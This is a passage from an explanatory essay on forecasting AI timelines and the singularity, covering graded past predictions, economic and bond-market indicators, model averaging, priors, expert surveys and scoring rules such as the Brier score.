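Most of that five-year error came from the starting figure. The economist William Nordhaus put the fastest machine of 2015 at about a third of the brain's speed, but it ran at about a thirtieth. With the right figure, his growth rate of 82 percent a year would have given early 2021. Someone who knew only that the forecast had missed might have blamed the growth law instead of the starting figure.

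Kurzweil made many predictions for years before 2045, and graders disagree about how many came true. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his earlier predictions and counted 86 percent as correct, including a dozen that he considered essentially right but a year or two off. Outside assessors gave him a much lower score. Graders can differ on whether a device has arrived once a laboratory has built one or, more strictly, only once most people own one.

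Forecasts of economic growth are easier to grade. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, compares Kurzweil's expectation of much faster growth with later statistics. Real growth stayed on trend and exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. In 2024 Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle", since output per hour should rise markedly if technology is replacing workers. These figures are evidence against his assumption that rapid progress in computing soon speeds up the whole economy, but not against the progress itself.

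Forecasts over a year or two have also failed. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several that came due in 2025. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this "mostly false", with the caveat that the uneven abilities of AI systems make it hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to "100k" that his company would have human-level AI by the end of the year. He defined human-level AI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step. His prediction was false, and his definition was specific enough to leave little doubt about it.

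Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that forecast precise enough to refute. Its author gives the forecast about a 6 percent chance of coming true and wishes that Anthropic had also published intermediate predictions. Without them, we could not tell from a miss in 2027 whether progress had slowed or Anthropic had underestimated how much progress powerful AI requires.

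### Ninety-five predictions

A single failed prediction may be bad luck, so researchers have also studied many predictions together. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predicted dates for the arrival of AI. It found that experts contradicted each other considerably, and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed. This would count against the skill of forecasters but not against the singularity itself, which could still happen in a year that nobody had good reason to predict.

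Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column separating the two groups. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date instead. One of its labels, "expert authority", marked predictions based on unexplained expert opinion, so an expert who gave an argument could count as a non-expert. Good, Kurzweil and three others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

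Armstrong then compared the predictions by occupation, using an edited version of the data. AGI researchers are those who work specifically on human-level AI.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". AGI researchers may be more optimistic because they know more, or they may have entered the field because they were optimistic. The table cannot separate the two explanations.

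The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that comparing failed predictions with all predictions is not the same as comparing old ones with new ones. Failed predictions are mostly short-range ones, however cautious the whole group was. If a hundred people in 1970 had predicted AI on dates spread evenly between 1980 and 2080, about a third of the predictions would have failed by 2012, all of them for dates within 42 years of 1970.

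Early researchers may have been fairly cautious. The edited data contain only six predictions from before 1980, and these were probably too early by later standards. But the 63 respondents to a 1970s survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie were apparently more pessimistic than that, and not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also finds that people who predict AI in public name earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. A history of public predictions therefore exaggerates how optimistic the field was.

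In the same data, forecasters' ages and their predicted waiting times for AI are almost entirely uncorrelated (r = −0.017). This counts against the popular suspicion that forecasters place AI just within their own lifetimes, because older forecasters would then predict shorter waits.

### How fast is reality compared with *AI 2027*?

Most of those 95 predictions gave only a date for AI, so nobody could check them before that date. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described what should happen in each part of 2025 and 2026 before AI systems automate programming and become superintelligent in 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that its overall timeline was close to the lead author's median when they began writing. He accepts that so much detail makes a scenario less likely to come true, but he values the specific hypotheses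 it provides.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. A score of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast as predicted.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
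| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The numerical predictions scored about 0.65 when averaged across categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would give 0.75, but seven of them concern computing power, and the group did not want that category to dominate the result. By July 2026, the group's estimate of the overall pace had risen to nearly 0.75.

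One score depends on which version of the forecast is used. The group had published a graph of expected time horizons that contained an error. Measured time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, which makes the forecast look much too fast. They grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the underlying model, so by that comparison the forecast looks almost exactly right.

The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was especially low. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, the grading team explained that the main reason was that they now thought AI had helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had believed when they wrote the scenario. Much of the apparent shortfall therefore came from misjudging the starting level rather than the rate of change.

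The group then used the overall score to adjust the forecast date. If events keep moving at 0.65 of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 0.75, it would run from mid-2027 to late 2028. The group moved the range for 0.65 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

This correction assumes that the scenario is wrong only about the speed of progress. But most of its predictions for 2025 concern the period before AI takes over AI research, and someone who expected steady exponential growth could have accepted nearly all of them. A low score is evidence against the assumed pace of ordinary progress, but hardly evidence about the intelligence explosion, which the scenario placed in 2027.

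A more demanding prediction can be checked at the end of 2026. On a central trajectory at the scenario's speed, AI systems should have an 80 percent time horizon of about three working weeks by then. In November 2026 the best systems had a 50 percent horizon of about one working week, and a system's 80 percent horizon is always shorter than its 50 percent horizon. The prediction is therefore very likely to fail. A trajectory built with the group's newer model is even less accurate, since it reaches a horizon of about a year by the same date.

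### Forecasts one year ahead

Other forecasters have been too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers from a survey of 421 people, taken at the start of 2025, with that year's actual AI progress.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
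| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

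The respondents expected more from AI than most people did. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet they underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Even if they had expected the actual revenue at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, to triple, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

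The most important result for testing singularity forecasts is that people who expected such machines by 2030 predicted a year of benchmark results about as well as people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores imply for the rest of the economy, so one year of results could not show which of them was right.

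In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert also substantially underestimates progress. Because some forecasters have overestimated progress and others have underestimated it, often for the same year, nobody can correct a new forecast simply by adding or subtracting a few years.

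### Signs in the economy

Economic statistics allow a test that does not depend on forecasters' track records. Nordhaus defines the singularity as economic growth above 20 percent a year and asks which changes should come before it. His answer depends on whether information can replace other inputs, such as labour and materials. If it can't, faster computers eventually stop mattering to growth, because people still need food and housing, which information cannot replace.

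In his model, output Y depends on labour and on capital K, and technology A makes capital more productive at a steady rate h. If capital can replace labour easily enough, which means an elasticity of substitution above 1, capital's share of national income rises towards 100 percent. Output is then almost proportional to AK:

Y = bAK

where b is a constant. Suppose that people invest a constant share s of output and that capital does not wear out. Capital then grows at the rate sY/K, or sbA, so output grows at the rate

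g = h + sbA

Since A grows exponentially, the growth rate does too. When Nordhaus assumed an elasticity of 1.25 and technology improving by 10 percent a year, growth rose past the top of his chart after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

This is "double" exponential growth, which is finite at every date. Kendiukhov objects that Nordhaus does not distinguish a singularity at a finite date from one that only approaches infinity over unlimited time. Even if every test came out positive, the results would still be consistent with a curve that is finite at every date.

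The table gives the tests in the 2015 version, with the American data Nordhaus used.

| Indicator | Expected before a singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Moves towards industries with fast-growing productivity | Shifts in spending slowed growth by up to 0.1 percentage points a year | Negative |
| Productivity | Grows faster and faster | Grew by 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
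| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose by about 0.47 points a year after 2000 | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | Fell by 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Capital relative to output | Rises quickly | Fell by 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive, but more than a century away |
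| Wages in private business | Grow faster and faster | Grew by 2.6% a year in the 1990s and 1.5% from 2000 to 2013 | Negative |

The 80 percent mark matters because growth in his simulation passes 20 percent a year at about that point. Nordhaus (2021) published the final version in an economics journal and again tentatively concluded that the singularity is not near. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises that paper's estimate as a century or more before growth reaches 20 percent.

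Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics miss much of the benefit of new technology. Nordhaus replied that companies buy about three-quarters of information technology, so its benefits should appear in the productivity of the industries that use it. Consumers' purchases of information technology make up about 2.5 percent of the economy. Nordhaus calculated that if statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, they would underestimate growth in the whole economy by 0.025 points, but the correct figure is 0.25 points. That error would be noticeable when productivity grows by 1.3 percent a year, but it would be far too small to account for missing growth of near 20 percent.

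The two tests with positive results are also the least exposed to this problem. They compare sums of money in the same year, so errors in measuring how prices and quality change over time hardly affect them. Nordhaus thought they might be the most useful tests, but he warned that economists do not understand why capital's share has risen, and that housing may account for much of the rise.

More recent figures do not change the overall result. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour grew by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in the 2010s but no faster than in the boom around 2000. Labour's share of income in non-farm business fell to about 54 percent in 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, leaving about 46 percent for capital. If capital's share rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would take another 72 years to reach 80 percent,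 so this test still gives a date of about 2100.

These results count against a gradual singularity that is already under way, in which information capital slowly takes over the economy, but they are much weaker evidence against a sudden one. If an AI sector made up 1 percent of the economy and doubled every year while everything else grew by 3 percent, total growth would be only 3.7 percent at first, which could be mistaken for an ordinary boom. It would reach 5.4 percent after two years and pass 20 percent after a little more than five. Shortages of power and equipment would probably keep the sector from doubling for that long, but the example shows how little warning there might be in national statistics.

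### What do bond prices reveal?

Investors have a reason to react before the statistics do, because the value of a thirty-year bond depends on what the world will be like in thirty years. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this to connect AI with real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. A simplified version of the theory is

r = δ + γg + m

Here r is the real interest rate, δ is people's impatience, and g is the growth they expect in their consumption. γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and m is the yearly chance of an event, such as human extinction, that makes money useless. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die soon, so interest rates have to be higher to attract savings. With δ at 1 percent, γ at 2 and m at zero, growth of 2 percent implies an interest rate of 5 percent,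 and growth of 20 percent implies 41 percent. Greater uncertainty lowers the rate, because people save more as a precaution.

Low interest rates are therefore evidence that investors are not sure of an early singularity, but not that they consider one impossible. If investors came to see a 10 percent chance of explosive growth or extinction long before a thirty-year bond matures, the bond's price would fall by about 10 percent, because it would be worth almost nothing to them in either case. Spread over thirty years, that fall would raise the bond's yield by only 0.35 percentage points. A 50 percent chance would raise the yield by 2.3 points, which would be much easier to detect.

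In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at changes in yields instead of their level. If investors learn something about the future of AI from a new model, long-term yields should move around its release. The first version of the study covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released models.

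Yields on US government bonds fell rather than rose around a typical model release. They dropped by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Many other events move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates and checked how often these produced equally large changes. In a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release, chance alone would produce changes this large about 4 percent of the time, after correcting for the many kinds of bonds tested. In a window of 30 days, the figure was 13 percent. A second method, which keeps the release dates and shifts the yields in time, gave weaker results of 8 percent for the short window and 15 percent for the long one. The evidence is therefore suggestive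 for the short window but inconclusive for the long one.

The study used forecasts from Metaculus, a site where users predict when general AI will arrive, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median predicted date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group. For that group, chance alone would produce such a result less than 1 percent of the time in the short window and 4 percent of the time in the long one. The pattern holds when any single release is left out, but leaving out some combinations of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

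In the simple theory, lower yields mean that investors expect less growth or see a smaller risk of an extreme event. According to Andrews and Farboodi, an average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because they set γ at 2. If thirty such revisions added up, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points in three years, which is hard to believe. Either other news offset most of the fall or the simple theory leaves something out.

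A smaller risk of extinction cannot be the whole explanation. Extinction would make both ordinary and inflation-protected bonds worthless, so a change in that risk should not alter the ratio of their prices when they mature on the same day. The ratio rose at long maturities, though the evidence was only marginally significant.

Economists have proposed several ways good news about AI could lower bond yields. The gains might go to people who own shares, while the savers who set bond prices expect to consume less. Or they might go to wealthy people who save a large part of their income and want safe assets. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests a third explanation, that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. This third explanation fits some of the evidence poorly, because yields on high-quality corporate bonds fell in much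 the same way and the price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fall after companies release closed models, which they keep on their own computers, but rise after the release of open ones, which anyone can download. AI's total effect on yields may therefore be smaller than the effect of the closed releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. The difference between open and closed releases also suggests that investors respond to who will profit from AI as well as to how fast it improves.

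The link between growth and interest rates is disputed. Chow and his co-authors found that medium-term real interest rates are higher in countries where people expect more growth, but several earlier studies, many of them using shorter-term rates, found a weak or even negative relationship. If yields had not moved at all, a critic could have said that the link is weak or the release dates were poorly chosen, rather than that investors ignore AI.

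Bond prices can at most show what investors believe. Investors read the same benchmark results and company announcements as other forecasters, so their agreement with a forecast would not be independent evidence that it is right.

### A threshold for acceleration

An AI company can observe the feedback loop more directly than bondholders can. Anthropic has set a threshold in advance, which is a sustained doubling in the speed of AI progress caused by AI itself. In its September 2026 system card, a report that accompanies a new model, the company judged that it had not reached this threshold. Anthropic is assessing its own models, using information that outsiders mostly cannot see.

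METR later estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. This does not settle whether the company has crossed the threshold, because part of the increase could come from more computing power, more staff or better ideas from people. Applying the threshold requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without help from AI.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is not enough to measure how much it speeds up research. AI Futures Project cites a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate that AI made their coding twice as fast. It also cites a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Even a correct figure for coding would overstate the effect on research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, doubling its speed makes the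 whole job only 1.33 times as fast, and infinitely fast coding would make it only twice as fast.

Crossing the threshold would be evidence that AI contributes a great deal to its own development, but it would not reveal whether a blow-up will follow, since automation can also cause a single burst of progress. On a hyperbola, the growth rate at time t is

g(t) = g₀/(1 − t/t*)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. The rate has doubled when half the time to the blow-up has passed, whatever the value of ε. It doubles again after half of the remaining time. If the first doubling of the pace takes twelve months, the second should take six and the third three.

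A company could therefore set a second threshold now, at four times the original pace. If the pace doubles in a year, someone who believes in the hyperbola would have to expect it to reach the second threshold six months later, while someone who expects a single burst would predict that it never will. The test would work only if the feedback was already running when that year began and the same people measured the pace in the same way throughout.

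## How should a date be stated when the data do not choose the curve?

A forecaster who cannot tell which curve is right can still state a probability for any year. She gives each curve a weight and combines their predictions, a method statisticians call model averaging.

### How the weights affect the answer

Suppose one model puts the singularity in 2030, another puts it in 2040, and in a third growth levels off and the singularity never comes. Before seeing any new data, a forecaster gives the three models prior weights, or chances of being right, of 30, 50 and 20 percent. Only the 2030 model has a singularity by 2035, so she gives that outcome a 30 percent chance.

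Then she gets new data that were twice as probable under the 2040 model as under either of the others. She doubles that model's weight, which makes the weights 30, 100 and 20, and rescales them to add up to 100 percent. The 2030 model now has 20 percent, the 2040 model 67 percent and the third model 13 percent. Her probability of a singularity by 2035 has fallen from 30 percent to 20 percent.

A colleague accepts the same models and data but gives prior weights of 50 percent to the 2030 model and 30 percent to the 2040 model. He therefore starts with a 50 percent chance of a singularity by 2035, and the data lower it to 38 percent. To reach her 20 percent, he would need data that favoured the 2040 model by six to one. The data changed her answer by 10 percentage points, less than the 20-point change in the starting probability from swapping the two prior weights. AIC and cross-validation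 can help measure how strongly data favour a model, but so far they have not separated the growth curves clearly enough to make the prior unimportant.

A forecaster whose models disagree should combine their probabilities rather than their dates. Suppose one model gives 2030, another gives 2040, and a third gives no singularity. Averaging the first two dates with weights in a ratio of 2 to 3 gives 2036, a year neither model predicts, and the third model has no date to average. Combining probabilities still involves judgement, even if every model gets the same weight. With three equal weights, the chance of a singularity by 2035 is 33 percent. If the forecaster splits the 2030 model into two slightly different versions and weights all four models equally, the chance becomes 50 percent.

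Averaging also does not correct a mistake that all the models share. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project combined three methods of dating the first automated coder, an AI system that could replace a company's programmers. The methods extrapolated time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The three dates were similar, which made Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, somewhat more confident. But the same few people had chosen the parameters for all three methods, and they admitted that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

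In its November report on Anthropic, METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI's contribution alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even in the most aggressive of their August forecasts, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent.

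Lifland and colleagues responded partly by discarding every simulated history that did not match METR's new estimate. In the median remaining history, AI systems can replace a company's human researchers by February 2027. But those histories come from a model that had given that estimate almost no chance, and Lifland and colleagues could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had failed.

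### Where can prior weights come from?

One source is the record of comparable projects, which forecasters call a reference class. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began. Each year she learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He asks what probability she should give, at the end of 2020, to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

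Davidson treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. The mathematician Laplace had a rule for such cases, by which the chance of success after n failures is 1/(n + 2). After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives 1/66 for the next year and about 20 percent for the next sixteen. Davidson rejects this result because the rule also implies a 50 percent chance of success in the very first year of research. In his preferred version, the first-year chance is 1/X, and after n failures the chance for the next year is

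1/(X + n)

From this, the chance of success within the next m years is m/(X + n + m − 1). For the sixteen years to 2036, it is 4 percent with X = 300 and 9 percent with X = 100. Davidson chose values in this region by asking how often people succeed at ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. The 64 failures have little effect, lowering the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The definition of a trial matters more. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in computing power instead of a year, the central estimate rises to 15 percent, because computing power was growing so fast. Davidson averaged several versions, assigned a 10 percent probability to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

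This method is useful because it does not require a growth curve, and a forecaster can't easily use it to get a favourite date without choosing a strange X. But X depends on the reference class. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* noted that the same prior should apply to mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality, which suggests that the classes are very broad. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the framework useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson does not claim that research literally consists of trials. He says that his inputs determine the result and that he set the weights by intuition. He also left out everything people have learned about AI systems since 1956, so his figure is a starting point that later evidence should change.

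Economic theory can supply weights for the curves by explaining why each has its shape. In another report, for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked whether world output might grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. Output per person in the richest countries has grown steadily, by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, but total output has accelerated over 10,000 years, on a curve that would reach infinity by 2047. Kremer's loop between population and invention can explain both the long acceleration and the recent steady growth, because the loop stopped working when birth rates fell. If AI systems could replace human workers and researchers, more output would again mean more workers and researchers, and growth should accelerate again.

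Theory also undermines the view that exponential growth is the neutral assumption. In most models that try to explain growth from within, growth stays exponential only if some parameter has exactly the right value, which economists call a knife-edge condition. In the growth equation used here, ε must be exactly zero, and a forecaster who spreads her prior smoothly over a range of values gives that single point zero probability. The economist Pietro Peretto has proposed a model in which market forces keep growth exponential, because new firms appear at just the rate needed to dilute research spending. Davidson gives this idea some weight, although it implies that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms.

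Economists built these theories to explain the historical record, so a forecaster who takes her weights from them can't also treat their fit to that record as fresh evidence. Davidson concludes that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible, but most economists don't draw that conclusion. In the most comprehensive survey he found, every expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. However, the experts were shown data only from the twentieth century, weren't asked about explosive growth, and rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

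Expert judgement can use evidence that no model includes, such as what researchers see inside their own companies. But nobody else can inspect that judgement, experts' past predictions have often been wrong, and their answers can change without new data. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster gave his dates, then corrected them after thinking more carefully, and added that his "views aren't that stable on reflection."

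### Does pooling experts solve the problem?

Asking many experts should cancel out some of this instability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records on shorter-range questions. The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and expected it in 2050 if it does arrive by then. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

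The date of 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' medians, a rough method, gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. By this estimate, the experts gave AGI an even chance of arriving by the late 2050s.

A median also hides disagreement. If 50 experts say 2030 and 51 say 2070, the median is 2070, but it becomes 2030 if one person switches from the later date to the earlier one. The institute's experts do not fall into two such groups, but Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in their forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Averages can also hide how much people change their minds. Over nine months, the experts' average rating of AI's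 expected impact by 2040 rose by only 0.2 on a ten-level scale. Among the participants who answered both times, 15 percent raised their rating by more than a full level and 11 percent lowered it by that much.

Lifland and colleagues named much earlier dates in November 2026, but for different events and under a different condition.

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
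| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

Definitions explain only part of the gap. A company could automate AI research long before AI outperformed professionals in every other office job, so forecasts of 2027 for the first and 2050 for the second would be compatible. But the event in the last row requires at least as much ability as the institute's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues still gave it about even odds of happening before 2028. The two groups therefore disagree about this event, although the institute's experts answered six months before METR's report. Some readers of the report also disagreed with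 Lifland and colleagues. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

Pooling experts' forecasts is a form of model averaging in which nobody has written down the models or the weights. It cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that the experts share.

Replacing the experts with AI forecasters would not remove this difficulty, because the date of the singularity is both an unusual question and a conditional one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but researchers still need to learn how that skill declines on unusual ones. AI systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what will happen if a certain party wins an election.

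### Testing a model on the past

Nagy and colleagues used hindcasting, which forecasters often call backtesting, to compare laws of falling costs. It can also show whether a growth model should have the weight it is given.

Whether a curve's prediction looks accurate can depend on small choices, such as which tasks are included in the measurement. An exponential curve drawn in late November 2025 through METR's time horizons for o3 and Opus 4.5 would have predicted a horizon of about seven hours for Opus 4.6 the following February. That is about 40 percent below what METR measured with all its tasks, but almost exactly what it measured without the publicly available ones.

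It would take many such comparisons to average out these accidents, and the record is too short to provide them. METR's series covers about seven and a half years. If a forecaster needs the first two and a half to fit a curve, the remaining five give her five separate tests of forecasts one year ahead, but only one test of a forecast five years ahead. She could make almost 50 one-year forecasts by refitting the curve every month, but each would share eleven of its twelve months with the next, so a single surprise could spoil a dozen of them.

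Hindsight also affects these tests. METR introduced time horizons in 2025 and measured the older systems retrospectively, so nobody in 2021 could have fitted this curve. Anyone who runs the backtest today knows how those years turned out when choosing which curves to try. The test also covers only ordinary growth, because no past period contains an intelligence explosion.

### Scoring a forecast before its date

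Forecasts published in advance avoid hindsight. A common way to grade them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she really believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 40 percent chance. If she says so, her expected score is

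0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.24

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 40 percent chance of happening. Her expected squared error is 0.24 if she says 40 percent and 0.33 if she says 10 or 70 percent. Without the squares, the rule would no longer be proper, meaning that an honest forecast would not always get the best expected score. Her expected error would be 0.48 if she said 40 percent and 0.40 if she said zero, so she would do better to say zero than to report what she believes.

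A forecast of the singularity alone can be scored only once, possibly decades from now. Forecasts on interim questions can be scored earlier. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to predict the longest 80 percent time horizon that any system would achieve by the end of the year. The best at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Three days before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The survey also asked when an 80 percent horizon of eight hours would be reached, and the median dates were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Those forecasts can probably be scored long before the same groups' forecasts of AGI.

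People with very different dates for a singularity can score about equally well on a forecasting question, as they did for 2025, unless the question concerns something on which their models disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to write questions about such disagreements. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a set about AI's effect on AI research, designed to find out what the panel expects of that feedback loop.

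### What should a forecast report?

In the example with three models, the forecaster could publish each model's date and weight, and an observation that would change the weights. Suppose she asks whether an index of AI progress will grow by more than 20 percent in 2028. The chance of this is 70 percent under the 2030 model, 20 percent under the 2040 model and 10 percent under the third model.

| Date under the model | Weight now | Weight if growth exceeds 20% | Weight if it does not |
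|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 64% | 13% |
| 2040 | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Never | 20% | 6% | 27% |

Readers already know that in 2029 she will have to raise her probability of a singularity by 2035 to 64 percent or lower it to 13 percent. Anyone who prefers other weights can replace hers and repeat the calculation. If she dropped the last row, "never", and rescaled the other two, her present probability of a singularity by 2035 would rise from 30 percent to 37.5 percent without any new evidence.

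A forecaster should say before the results arrive which observation would change her date, and outsiders should be able to check it. In November 2026 forecasters could find support for revising their dates in either direction. METR's report pointed to faster progress. But thezvi quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted, so readers could not check them. Naam relied on OpenAI's data about its own researchers' tasks, which pointed to slower progress than METR's trend. A forecaster who had not said beforehand which measure she would rely on could choose whichever suited her date.

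She should also show which parameter affects the date most. The AI Futures Project's simplest model from August 2026 has three parameters. The model assumes that the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, minus one, doubles at a steady rate until the factor is large enough for an automated coder. Kokotajlo's central values were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one value at a time.

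| Change | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Required speed-up of 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |
| Present speed-up of 4 instead of 2 | 13 |
| Present speed-up of 1.04 instead of 2 | 44 |

The value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, which he based on a METR study. Changing the estimate of the present speed-up, which seems the easiest of the three to know, can therefore move the date by about two and a half years.

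Readers need to know the forecast's conditions too. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project did not make clear whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its documentation implied that they did, while some authors assumed they did not. The group now forecasts only what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. This makes the forecast clearer but harder to refute, because a missed date will not count against it if someone deliberately slows development.

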